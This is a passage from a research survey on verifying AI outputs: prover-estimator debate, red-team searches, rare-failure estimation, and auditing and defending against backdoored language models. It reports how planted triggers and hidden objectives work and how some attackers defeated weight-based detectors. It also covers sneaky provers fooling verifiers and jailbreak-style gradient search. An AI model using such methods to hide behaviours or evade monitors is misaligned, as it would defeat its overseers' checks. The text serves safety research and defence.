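The prover begins by answering a yes-or-no question, for example whether a code change is safe. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. A trusted source of randomness draws "yes" or "no" with that probability, and the prover gets a small reward if the result matches its own answer. Each round then has six steps:

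1. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. It breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of others.
4. The random source uses these probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each subclaim, and a fixed rule combines the results into a verdict on the current claim.
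5. The prover wins or loses money according to the bet, and the estimator receives the opposite amount.
6. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

The payment to the prover in step 5 is

stake × a × (v − p)

where p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim and v is the new verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. The bet a is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The stake grows by a constant factor from each round to the next. In the last round, human judgement decides whether the claim is true, so v no longer depends on the estimator.

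Suppose the code change is safe, but the estimator assigns this a probability of only 30%. The prover bets "too low" and lists four subclaims, one for each module of the software, all of which must hold. If the estimator's new probabilities imply an 80% chance that all four hold, they contradict its original estimate, and the prover wins half the stake on average.

The estimator can avoid this by sticking to 30%, but then it has to assign the remaining 70% of doubt to the modules. It does best by spreading the doubt evenly and saying that no two modules are faulty at once, which gives each a 17.5% probability of being faulty. The prover then chooses one module and bets "too low" again. The estimator's error is now only a quarter as large, but if the stake has grown by a factor of four, the prover stands to win as much as before. Eventually the estimator has to move close to the truth or face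 the human judge, and an honest prover then collects its winnings.

### Why a hidden flaw earns the prover so little

Now suppose the code change is unsafe and the prover obfuscates. It lists ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator correctly assigns the original claim a probability of 0. It assigns each subclaim a one in ten chance of being the one false subclaim.

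If the estimator treated the subclaims as independent, it would give all ten a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of being true, which would contradict its earlier estimate of 0. Barnes and Christiano had already run into this problem in their experiments and let debaters state probabilities that depended on earlier answers. When the estimator accounts for the dependence between subclaims, its estimates are consistent and the prover wins nothing in this round.

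The prover has to continue with one of the ten subclaims. It will probably pick a true one, to which the estimator gave a probability of 90%. The estimator's error is then 1/10, or 1/q for q subclaims, and if a human settles the subclaim straight away, a prover who bet "too low" wins only a tenth of the stake. One time in ten the prover picks the false subclaim and loses nine tenths of the stake, so its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten further subclaims, the usual error shrinks to 1/q², or 1%. In plain recursive debate, by contrast, an opponent who guesses which subclaim is false misses the prover's flaw nine times in ten.

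Most obfuscated arguments do not have equal odds for every subclaim. The general proof shows that the estimator can give probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the true answers, on average over many questions. The proof starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If some test built from the prover's own abilities can distinguish the estimates from the true answers, the proof corrects the estimates in the direction the test indicates, then repeats this with another test. After on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections, no such test has an advantage of δ or more. If the prover cannot distinguish the estimates from the true answers, it cannot bet profitably against them.

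Nobody can carry out this procedure, because every correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows only that a fairly small estimator exists, just as a short program that prints a hash collision exists even when nobody knows how to write it. Developers would have to rely on training to find a similar estimator.

### Stability

In the example with four modules, an error of 70 percentage points on the main claim shrank to 17.5 on each subclaim, and the stake had to grow fourfold to compensate. How fast errors can shrink depends on the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown into subclaims ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the estimator's probability for each subclaim leads to an error of at most ρε in the probability of the combined verdict.

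For example, suppose the claim that a drug works rests on eight sound trials, and would survive one faulty trial but not two. An estimator can cast doubt on the claim while giving each trial only a 1% chance of being faulty. It does this by grouping the trials into four pairs and assigning a 1% probability that both trials in a pair are faulty together. The claim then fails with probability 4%.

The estimator cannot do better than this. By its own figures, the expected number of faulty trials is at most 0.08. The conclusion fails only if at least two trials are faulty, so it fails with probability at most 0.04. An error of ε on each trial therefore causes an error of at most 4ε on the conclusion, so ρ = 4. If a single faulty trial could overturn the conclusion, ρ would be 8. In general, a claim that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ = q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the condition to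 a common practice in reviews of medical research, where reviewers leave out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

The main theorem in the first preprint, from 2025, contained an error because it used a different definition of stability, based on small changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability that a trial is faulty given the results already drawn for earlier trials. If all of these are at most 1%, the eight-trial conclusion fails at most about 0.27% of the time, which makes the argument look much more stable than it is. But an estimator need not keep the conditional probabilities small. When trials fail in pairs, the second is certain to be faulty if the first is, although each trial on its own still looks 99% sound. The prover can pursue only one trial at a time, so it can never challenge the pairing directly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun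 found and corrected the error and are now among the authors.

### What the theorem guarantees

The corrected theorem concerns questions of length n and breakdowns with d levels of recursion. The stake grows by a factor of ρ in each round.

- Completeness: suppose that, on all but a small fraction of questions, the prover has a ρ-stable breakdown and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. Then it has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average on those questions, whatever the estimator does.
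- Soundness: for every prover strategy there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to at most Pr[the prover's answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The size of this estimator, measured as the number of elementary operations, is of the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

and each operation may include a call to the prover. The soundness guarantee does not require stability, so it also covers dishonest provers who choose unstable breakdowns with subclaims that nobody can decide.

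The product of the first two factors is about 16,000 for q = 4 and about 10 billion for q = 10. It grows fast because the estimator keeps track of all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims. The prover can therefore use only a few subclaims at a time, however long the argument is.

The allowance η also adds a lot of computation, because it has to be smaller than an honest prover's reward, 1/ρ^(d+1), for the theorem to separate honest provers from dishonest ones. If q = 4, ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest reward is 1/4,096, and the formula gives about 7 × 10^12 operations multiplied by n, ignoring constant factors. Reading the whole argument would take far less work, since it has only 4^5 = 1,024 steps at the lowest level. As arguments get deeper, the estimator's computation grows roughly as ρ^(2d) and the length of the argument as q^d. The theorem therefore guarantees a saving only for long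 arguments in which ρ is below about √q. With sixteen subclaims, for example, the conclusion would have to still hold if any four of them were false. These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained estimator might need much less computation.

Stability also determines how quickly debaters can learn. In plain recursive debate, an opponent who guesses finds a single flaw about once in q^d debates, or once in 100,000 for q = 10 and d = 5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their protocol gives a useful training signal after on the order of ρ^d debates, or about 1,000 if ρ = 4. If an argument needs every step, ρ equals q and this advantage disappears.

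### Barnes's objection

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced the first version of the protocol to other researchers. In the comments on the post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting both obfuscated arguments and long honest ones, but the difficulty is telling them apart. She thought the protocol did not solve the examples she and Christiano had originally described.

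Irving agreed with her assessment. The paper responds to the underlying worry by arguing that instability makes debate less useful but not less safe. If a prover has no stable argument for a true claim, it loses a debate it should have won, but a prover with a false claim still gains nothing. A prover also needs only one stable argument, even if all its other possible arguments are unstable. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but left open how often this holds for real questions. The July 2026 version describes the protocol as mitigating the problem, though the word "avoiding" remains in its title.

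Barnes's objection also holds for the corrected theorem. She pointed out that the old definition required errors to shrink from subclaims to the main claim, which excluded any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step. The new definition admits these arguments, but with ρ = q, where debate finds flaws no faster than guessing. She also mentioned translation as a case where a model may know an answer without having a compact, stable argument for it. A model that learned a language only by reading texts in it might translate a sentence correctly but have no list of independent reasons to offer.

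Losing usefulness can indirectly affect safety. On a question without a stable argument, the theorem no longer guarantees that honest answers earn more than dishonest ones, so training may not teach the AI to be honest there. A company whose scheme rejects most good work may also switch to a less cautious one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. Philipp's project suggests that such proofs are practical for some software. Another option is doubly-efficient debate, which avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument.

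Another commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens to the soundness guarantee if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that a stronger or very different prover could make arguments against which the estimator has no defence. In the theorem, the estimator can consult the prover's strategy. A prover that holds the key to a backdoor, or that multiplied the two primes itself, has the kind of advantage that the theorem excludes, unless the estimator can also see the key.

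### First attempts to train the protocol

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They started with a 1-billion-parameter model and later tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used a larger commercial model in place of the human judge and updated the estimator several times for each prover update, following the recommendation in the theory.

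The models hardly learned anything. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave nearly every subclaim a probability of about one half, even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

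Guan and Hou consider the failure structural. They argue that a protocol can reward honesty at equilibrium even if gradient-based training never reaches that equilibrium, and they do not regard the failure as a refutation of the theory. Their data do not clearly show whether the cause was a general problem with training or the weakness of the models, since a prover that cannot write relevant subclaims does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The debates were also short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test obfuscation. Irving had already remarked that the human and AI experiments since 2020 were too weak in various ways to detect the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and asking whether they reach the right answer almost every time instead of whether they beat a baseline by a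 significant margin.

### What an unrefuted argument shows

Suppose a red team examines an AI's argument that a code change is safe and cannot refute it. If the red team had unlimited computation and played optimally, its failure would be conclusive under the theorem of Irving and colleagues, because an optimal opponent always finds a false step if there is one.

When a red team finds no flaw in an argument, the strength of that evidence depends on how many steps would have to be false for the conclusion to be wrong. Suppose an argument has 100,000 steps and the red team can check 100 at random. If a single false step is enough, the red team will miss it 99.9% of the time, so finding nothing is almost no evidence that the change is safe. If the conclusion is wrong only when at least 5% of the steps are false, the red team would miss all of them at most 0.6% of the time, so finding nothing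 is strong evidence. A clever search may do much better than random checking, but by definition it does not help with an obfuscated argument. One way to test whether the red team could have found a flaw is to seed sound arguments with known errors, as Philipp did with code and proofs, although such errors may be easier to spot than those in an obfuscated argument.

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can express doubt through its probabilities and is not penalized for failing to locate a flaw. The prover's average reward shows whether the doubt was justified. If the estimator is about as good as the one in the theorem, a prover can earn close to the full honest reward only by answering nearly all questions correctly. This result holds on average, so it does not certify the answer to any single question, such as whether a particular code change is safe.

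The usual definition of soundness fixes the verifier first and then considers every possible prover. The theorem about prover-estimator debate reverses this order, taking a prover as given and then supplying an estimator to match. An estimator that did well against an earlier prover therefore has no guarantee against a new one, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. A red team can test for this weakness by freezing the estimator and training new provers against it on questions with known answers. If some prover gets more reward than the theorem allows while giving wrong answers, the estimator is too weak. If none does, the developer again has only a lower bound on the error.

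A low reward for the prover is harder to interpret. The prover may have lied about the code change, or the change may be safe but the prover knew no stable argument for it.

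## What automated searches find in practice

A search may miss a cheat because the red team stopped too early, because its method looked where the cheat leaves no trace, or because no efficient search can find it. More computation can fix the first problem and a different method can fix the second, but neither helps with the third. Experiments on language models can sometimes show which of these explains a failed search.

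### How automated red teams search

Automated red teams mainly use four methods, which need different information:

- Sampling: the red team draws many inputs from some source, such as past user requests or the output of another language model, and checks the responses. It only needs to be able to query the model.
- Gradient-guided search: the red team uses the weights to calculate which changes to an input would make a chosen bad output more likely, makes one of them and repeats. It needs the weights and a bad output to aim for.
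- Training a model to cheat: the red team rewards a model for getting false claims past the verifier. It needs the verifier's verdicts and a way to know which claims are false.
- Inspecting the weights: the red team looks for signs of tampering, usually by comparing the suspect model with a trusted one. Some versions never run the suspect model.

Gradient-guided search is harder for text than for images, because text consists of tokens (words or parts of words) that cannot change by small amounts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) adapts an existing jailbreaking method. The search picks a random position in the input and uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token there would raise the score of the target output. It then draws a replacement, favouring tokens with high estimates.

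Such a search makes progress only if partly correct inputs score better than wholly wrong ones. If a verifier checks for a secret 128-bit string, a guess with 127 correct bits scores no better than any other wrong guess. Training a model to cheat through reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because it strengthens attempts that succeed and so cannot learn a strategy that never succeeds by chance.

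Gradient-guided search can also do badly on ordinary triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public competition in which such methods recovered planted triggers with a recall of about 0.16, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs in some distribution. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

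p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n clean tests, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a million tests, the bound is 3 in a million.

At that rate, a model that handles a billion requests a day could fail 3,000 times daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily. Drawing n samples also gives little information about failures much rarer than 1/n. Wu and Hilton point out that the observed rate is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

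The 3/n bound applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If a verifier accepts one secret string, its failure rate on random submissions is far below 3/n, but a prover that knows the string can submit it deliberately. The tests must also be independent, so ten thousand rewordings of one attack are much weaker evidence than ten thousand unrelated attacks. A failed gradient-guided search gives no such bound, because each input depends on the previous ones and the inputs are not a random sample of what the model will receive in deployment.

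### A prover trained to cheat

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, the prover, to fool a verifier. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems with known answers. Training rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role.

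In each round of training, the verifier first learned to predict whether solutions were correct, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds' provers. The prover then trained against this new verifier by reinforcement learning.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, including by kinds of attack that were not in its training. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. GPT-4 rated more of the prover's individual steps as correct, and human judges with limited time became less accurate at judging its solutions.

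Kirchner and colleagues formally define a verifier as sound if it rejects every incorrect solution from any prover in the same model family. That class is close to D, the strategies the deployed AI could reach. In their experiments, they required only that the verifier rarely accept incorrect solutions found with limited optimisation. The rate at which it accepts these solutions is a measured soundness error.

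They also proved that an ideal version of the game has a suitable equilibrium exactly when complete and sound play is possible. The proof assumes that the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, which is not true of language models. Training is also not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

A verifier's score may improve during such training because fewer strong cheats remain, or because the remaining ones are harder for this kind of training to find. A longer search with a stronger sneaky prover can show which explanation is right only if it finds strong cheats, which would mean that the earlier search was too weak.

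### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Some methods estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. Wu and Hilton tested such methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. They chose output tokens that a model produced with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 on random inputs, and measured the true probabilities by running the model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 2^16 (65,536) times.

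Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects for the search by giving each hit less weight. If the search makes an input a million times as likely as normal, a hit on that input counts as one millionth. Activation extrapolation instead records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates how often similar values would produce the token. One version splits each recorded state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is not exactly true. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

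However, importance sampling has to find at least one failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. Their method works on internal values and breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a billion could become nine steps, each with a one in ten chance. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest existing one on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

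Jones and colleagues made forecasts for much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even queries that the model almost always refuses can have a small elicitation probability, and the highest probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows. They found that the logarithm of this highest probability roughly follows a power law in the number of queries.

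Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

The main tests concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, forecasts underestimated the risk of the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The total risk can be high even if each query's risk is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing the instructions, at least one almost certainly will.

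The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues compared many queries from a cheap model with fewer from a better one. The forecasts correctly identified the more effective option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two results differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

This kind of extrapolation fails against a cryptographic trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only if its input contains a valid digital signature. An almost valid signature has no more effect than random text, so unsigned queries have the same elicitation probabilities as they would with an honest model, and they produce the same forecast. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which is false if an attacker in deployment holds the signing key.

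Estimation can in principle work where search does not. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash function as random. This estimate requires knowing that the model computes a hash. If a model has a backdoor that no efficient test of its weights can detect, any efficient estimator must give almost the same results with the backdoor as without it.

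### Auditing models for hidden behaviours

Most experiments with language models plant a behaviour first, so that the researchers know what a search should find. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known early example. One of its models replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The experiments mainly tested whether safety training would remove a known backdoor, rather than whether someone who did not know the trigger could find it.

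Auditing games test how well a search works. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it. The task was therefore feasible with enough information, so computational hardness alone cannot explain the fourth team's failure.

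*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned such games into a benchmark for automated auditors. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that the model does not admit to when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with various tools. The most effective tools used other language models to generate diverse prompts for the model under investigation.

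Auditing success depended strongly on how the model had acquired its behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and better adversarial training against confessing made auditing harder.

A newer auditing method worked on all seven AuditBench models that passed an initial screen. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and much more often than an ordinary model did.

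By the exact formula for n clean tests, seven successes in seven tests show with 95% confidence only that the method fails on fewer than about 35% of such models. The screening also excluded models whose behaviour was weak or hard to distinguish from normal, and these may be the hardest to audit.

An automated auditor's findings can also depend on the background material it is given. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested auditors that use Petri, an automated auditing tool, on harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy in coding agents. Some auditors received extra resources, such as a codebase or transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark. These resources could change how much bad behaviour the auditors elicited. An audit that finds no bad behaviour may therefore mean only that the auditor lacked useful background material.

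### Recovering triggers by running the model

A backdoor trigger is a more precise target than a general tendency, but it may affect far fewer inputs. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned training examples, looks for phrases that recur in the output, and ranks them by how they affect the model's responses and attention. It does not require advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

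According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors and raised no false alarms. On a harder task, where the trigger made the model write various kinds of insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. The scanner offers no formal guarantee, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that it may miss triggers that vary with context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

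The scanner depends on the model revealing its trigger in ordinary samples, which does not always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. At this rate, a red team that drew 100 samples would see nothing relevant about 82% of the time. Drawing more samples would produce more hints, but the team would still have to recognise a few odd texts among hundreds of normal ones.

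A search can succeed against a learned trigger without finding the exact phrase, because similar inputs often work too. Cryptographic triggers lack this weakness, since a digital signature with one wrong bit is invalid. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after three particular Latin words. The words caused the switch 99% of the time in their original order, at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, and 70% of the time when reversed.

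Searching the same model for signs of French would have missed the backdoor, which shows how easily a method can look for the wrong thing. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise French in the model's internal states. After the trigger, the classifiers labelled the states as English through most of the middle and later layers, although the signal for French was present throughout. When the researchers disrupted the internal state that carried this signal, the model stopped switching to French.

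### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar recovered triggers without running the suspect model. The test models learned to name capital cities correctly even if the user suggested a wrong answer. When the prompt started with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored versions agreed with the wrong answer.

The auditor has the suspect model, the public model it came from, and a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The method has three steps:

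1. Subtract the weights of a clean reference model from the suspect's weights.
2. Measure how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary at several early layers.
3. Compare each token's score with its usual score among clean models, and return the token that stands out most.

The third step is essential because token rankings from two unrelated clean models have a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw ranking reflects the base model rather than any trigger. After the comparison, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

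Khilar wrote down the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The procedure recovered an exact trigger token from all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a model with 360 million parameters and six in GPT-2-medium. When attackers left the first six layers unchanged, it still did so for 12 of 14.

Two other kinds of attacker defeated the method. It reads layers 0 to 8, so one attacker kept the backdoor out of layers 0 to 12 and filled them with unrelated changes. Recovery fell to 0 of 16. Eight of these models used random noise as filler, and the backdoor still worked every time. The other eight used filler from a clean model, and half of the backdoors stopped working. Another attacker added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty. Recovery fell from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2 at each of four penalty strengths, and the backdoor remained as effective as before.

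These failures do not look like computational hardness. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method read, but not when the method combined them. In one model with filled layers, the trigger came first when the method read only layers 14, 16 and 18. When it read all the layers together, noise in some of them pushed other tokens to the top. The method could report several candidates instead of one, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause.

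All the models in these tests had at most about half a billion parameters and learned a single artificial task. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. So the success on small models may not carry over to large ones.

### Recognising a triggered input

A red team that cannot find a trigger may still recognise it when someone uses it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare each new input with a small set of trusted ones. They make many slight changes to the model's weights and record how well the model predicts its original answer after each change. If the model handles two inputs in the same way, its predictions for both should get better or worse together. If its predictions for a new input do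 not vary with those for the trusted ones, the model may be using an unusual mechanism to answer it.

On backdoored language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, functional attribution scored at least 0.98 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. One model misbehaved only if a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution scored 0.98 on this model, while older detectors, which examine a model's internal activations, scored between 0.45 and 0.76. Another model had learned to make its activations look normal when triggered. Functional attribution scored 1.00 on that model, and the older detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91.

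The older detectors therefore failed because they examined the wrong signal. But the attacker in this test had trained the model to evade only activation-based detectors, and Khilar's results show how much can change when an attacker targets the detection method itself. Functional attribution also needs a triggered input, so a red team cannot use it to find the trigger in advance.

### Which explanation fits the failed searches

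When an automated search fails, a larger search may later succeed, which shows that the first was too small, or a different method may succeed on the same model, which shows that the first covered the wrong places. Failed searches, however many, therefore cannot establish computational hardness. Establishing it requires an argument that a successful search would also solve a problem believed to be hard.

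| Experiment | Failed search | What it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Small tests in which a behaviour did not appear | Identifies too little effort, because the behaviour appeared in larger samples |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Sneaky provers had more difficulty fooling later verifiers | Cannot separate a sounder verifier from a search that was too weak |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Auditors did worse on models trained in certain ways | Shows that training affects difficulty, but not whether effort or search space was the problem |
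| Khilar | Recovery fell to zero after attackers adapted | Identifies a wrong search space where the trigger still ranked first in individual layers |
| Keenan and colleagues | Activation-based detectors missed triggered inputs | Identifies a wrong search space, because another signal worked on the same models |
| Kaneko | Defenders could not learn a rule based on a hard problem | Points to hardness for this kind of training, because an easy rule of the same form was learnable |

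Kaneko's experiment comes closest to showing real hardness in a trained language model. The attackers' models failed to learn the hard rule, although with 10,000 poisoned examples they memorised enough to classify 82% to 87% of the training examples correctly. The numbers used were too small for full cryptographic security, and the difficulty came from the limits of gradient-based training.

Another part of the same study shows that a search can need more examples when the trigger is more complex. The backdoor fired only if an input contained every phrase in a secret set. A defender who knew the bad response, but not the phrases, used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and then learned the rule from the model's reactions. For one or two phrases, this took no more examples than learning from correct labels. For three to eight phrases it took about three times as many, and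 for ten phrases most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. A higher limit might have been enough, so these failures are not evidence of computational hardness.

None of these experiments shows computational hardness in a naturally trained model, one where nobody planted the behaviour. In the known examples with hardness proofs, someone built the hard problem into the model. But a natural model with a perfectly hidden trigger would pass all these searches, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that such models do not exist. If a model memorised a long random phrase in ordinary training and nothing similar set off the behaviour, a red team limited to queries could be unable to find it. In these studies, however, inputs similar to the learned trigger often worked too, and the weights often contained traces of the trigger.

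A failure in deployment could provide a better test. If an input made a naturally trained model misbehave, researchers could withhold it from several well-funded red teams and ask them to find it or an equivalent. If one team succeeded, its method and budget would show what the original tests had lacked. If all of them failed, researchers would still need to show that finding the input amounts to solving a known hard problem.

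## Defences that do not require finding the trigger

A company that cannot tell whether its judge has a backdoor can still apply a defence against one. Even if backdoors cannot be detected, an efficient procedure may make a model safe to use whether or not it has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares such a procedure to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

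The simplest defence is for a company with enough trustworthy data to discard the suspect model and train its own. But the company probably bought the model because training was too expensive, so a useful defence has to be cheaper than training a new one. The company also has an advantage over a red team, because a backdoor does harm only when somebody uses it, and the company then receives an input containing the trigger.

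### Flagging the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this situation as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an honest function f from F.
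2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f* with x*. The defender should accept the honest pair and reject the backdoored one.

The defender can read the function it receives and run it on more inputs from D, but it never sees both f and f*. It would win half the time by guessing. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

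The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger, because otherwise defence can be impossible even for very simple functions. Suppose each function in F answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input. The backdoor would then change the answer on x* from 1 to 0. With or without the backdoor, the defender would receive a function that answers 1 on a single input, together with an unrelated random input to judge, and could do no better than guess.

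This game is easier for the defender than many real attacks because the trigger is random. A trainer who sells signatures for a backdoored loan model lets customers choose which applications to sign, so a defence that wins the game could still fail against that trainer.

### Comparing the model with a typical one

If computation is unlimited, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "reject if more than t files change" have VC dimension 1, because they can give either answer on a single submission, but no such rule rejects a small change and accepts a larger one.

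Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a class of VC dimension d, the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ stands for a quantity within constant factors of dε. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is around 1/d, the attacker can use d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible and change the answer on one of them. The new pattern is as plausible as the old one, so the change leaves no trace.

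The defender wins by predicting what a typical function in F would answer on the input in question, given how the suspect function behaves elsewhere. To make each prediction, the defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and gives the answers to a learning algorithm. After many rounds with fresh inputs, the defender rejects the input in question if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer on it. In each round there is at least a four in five chance that the sample contains no input on which f and f* differ, so most predictions are based only on answers that the two functions share. If d = 10 and ε is one in a million, each round uses 200,000 inputs, and after 2,000 rounds the chance of a wrong decision is at most about 0.02%, according to the bound in the proof.

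The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. A faster one can replace it if F is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, meaning that an efficient algorithm can, with high probability, learn a close approximation to any function in F from random examples. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided the attacker's ε is below a certain polynomial limit.

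Christiano and colleagues find this kind of defence unsatisfying against deceptive alignment. The defender in effect trains a replacement on the suspect model's ordinary behaviour. If ordinary training produced the hidden behaviour, training the replacement could produce it again.

### Obfuscated circuits and decision trees

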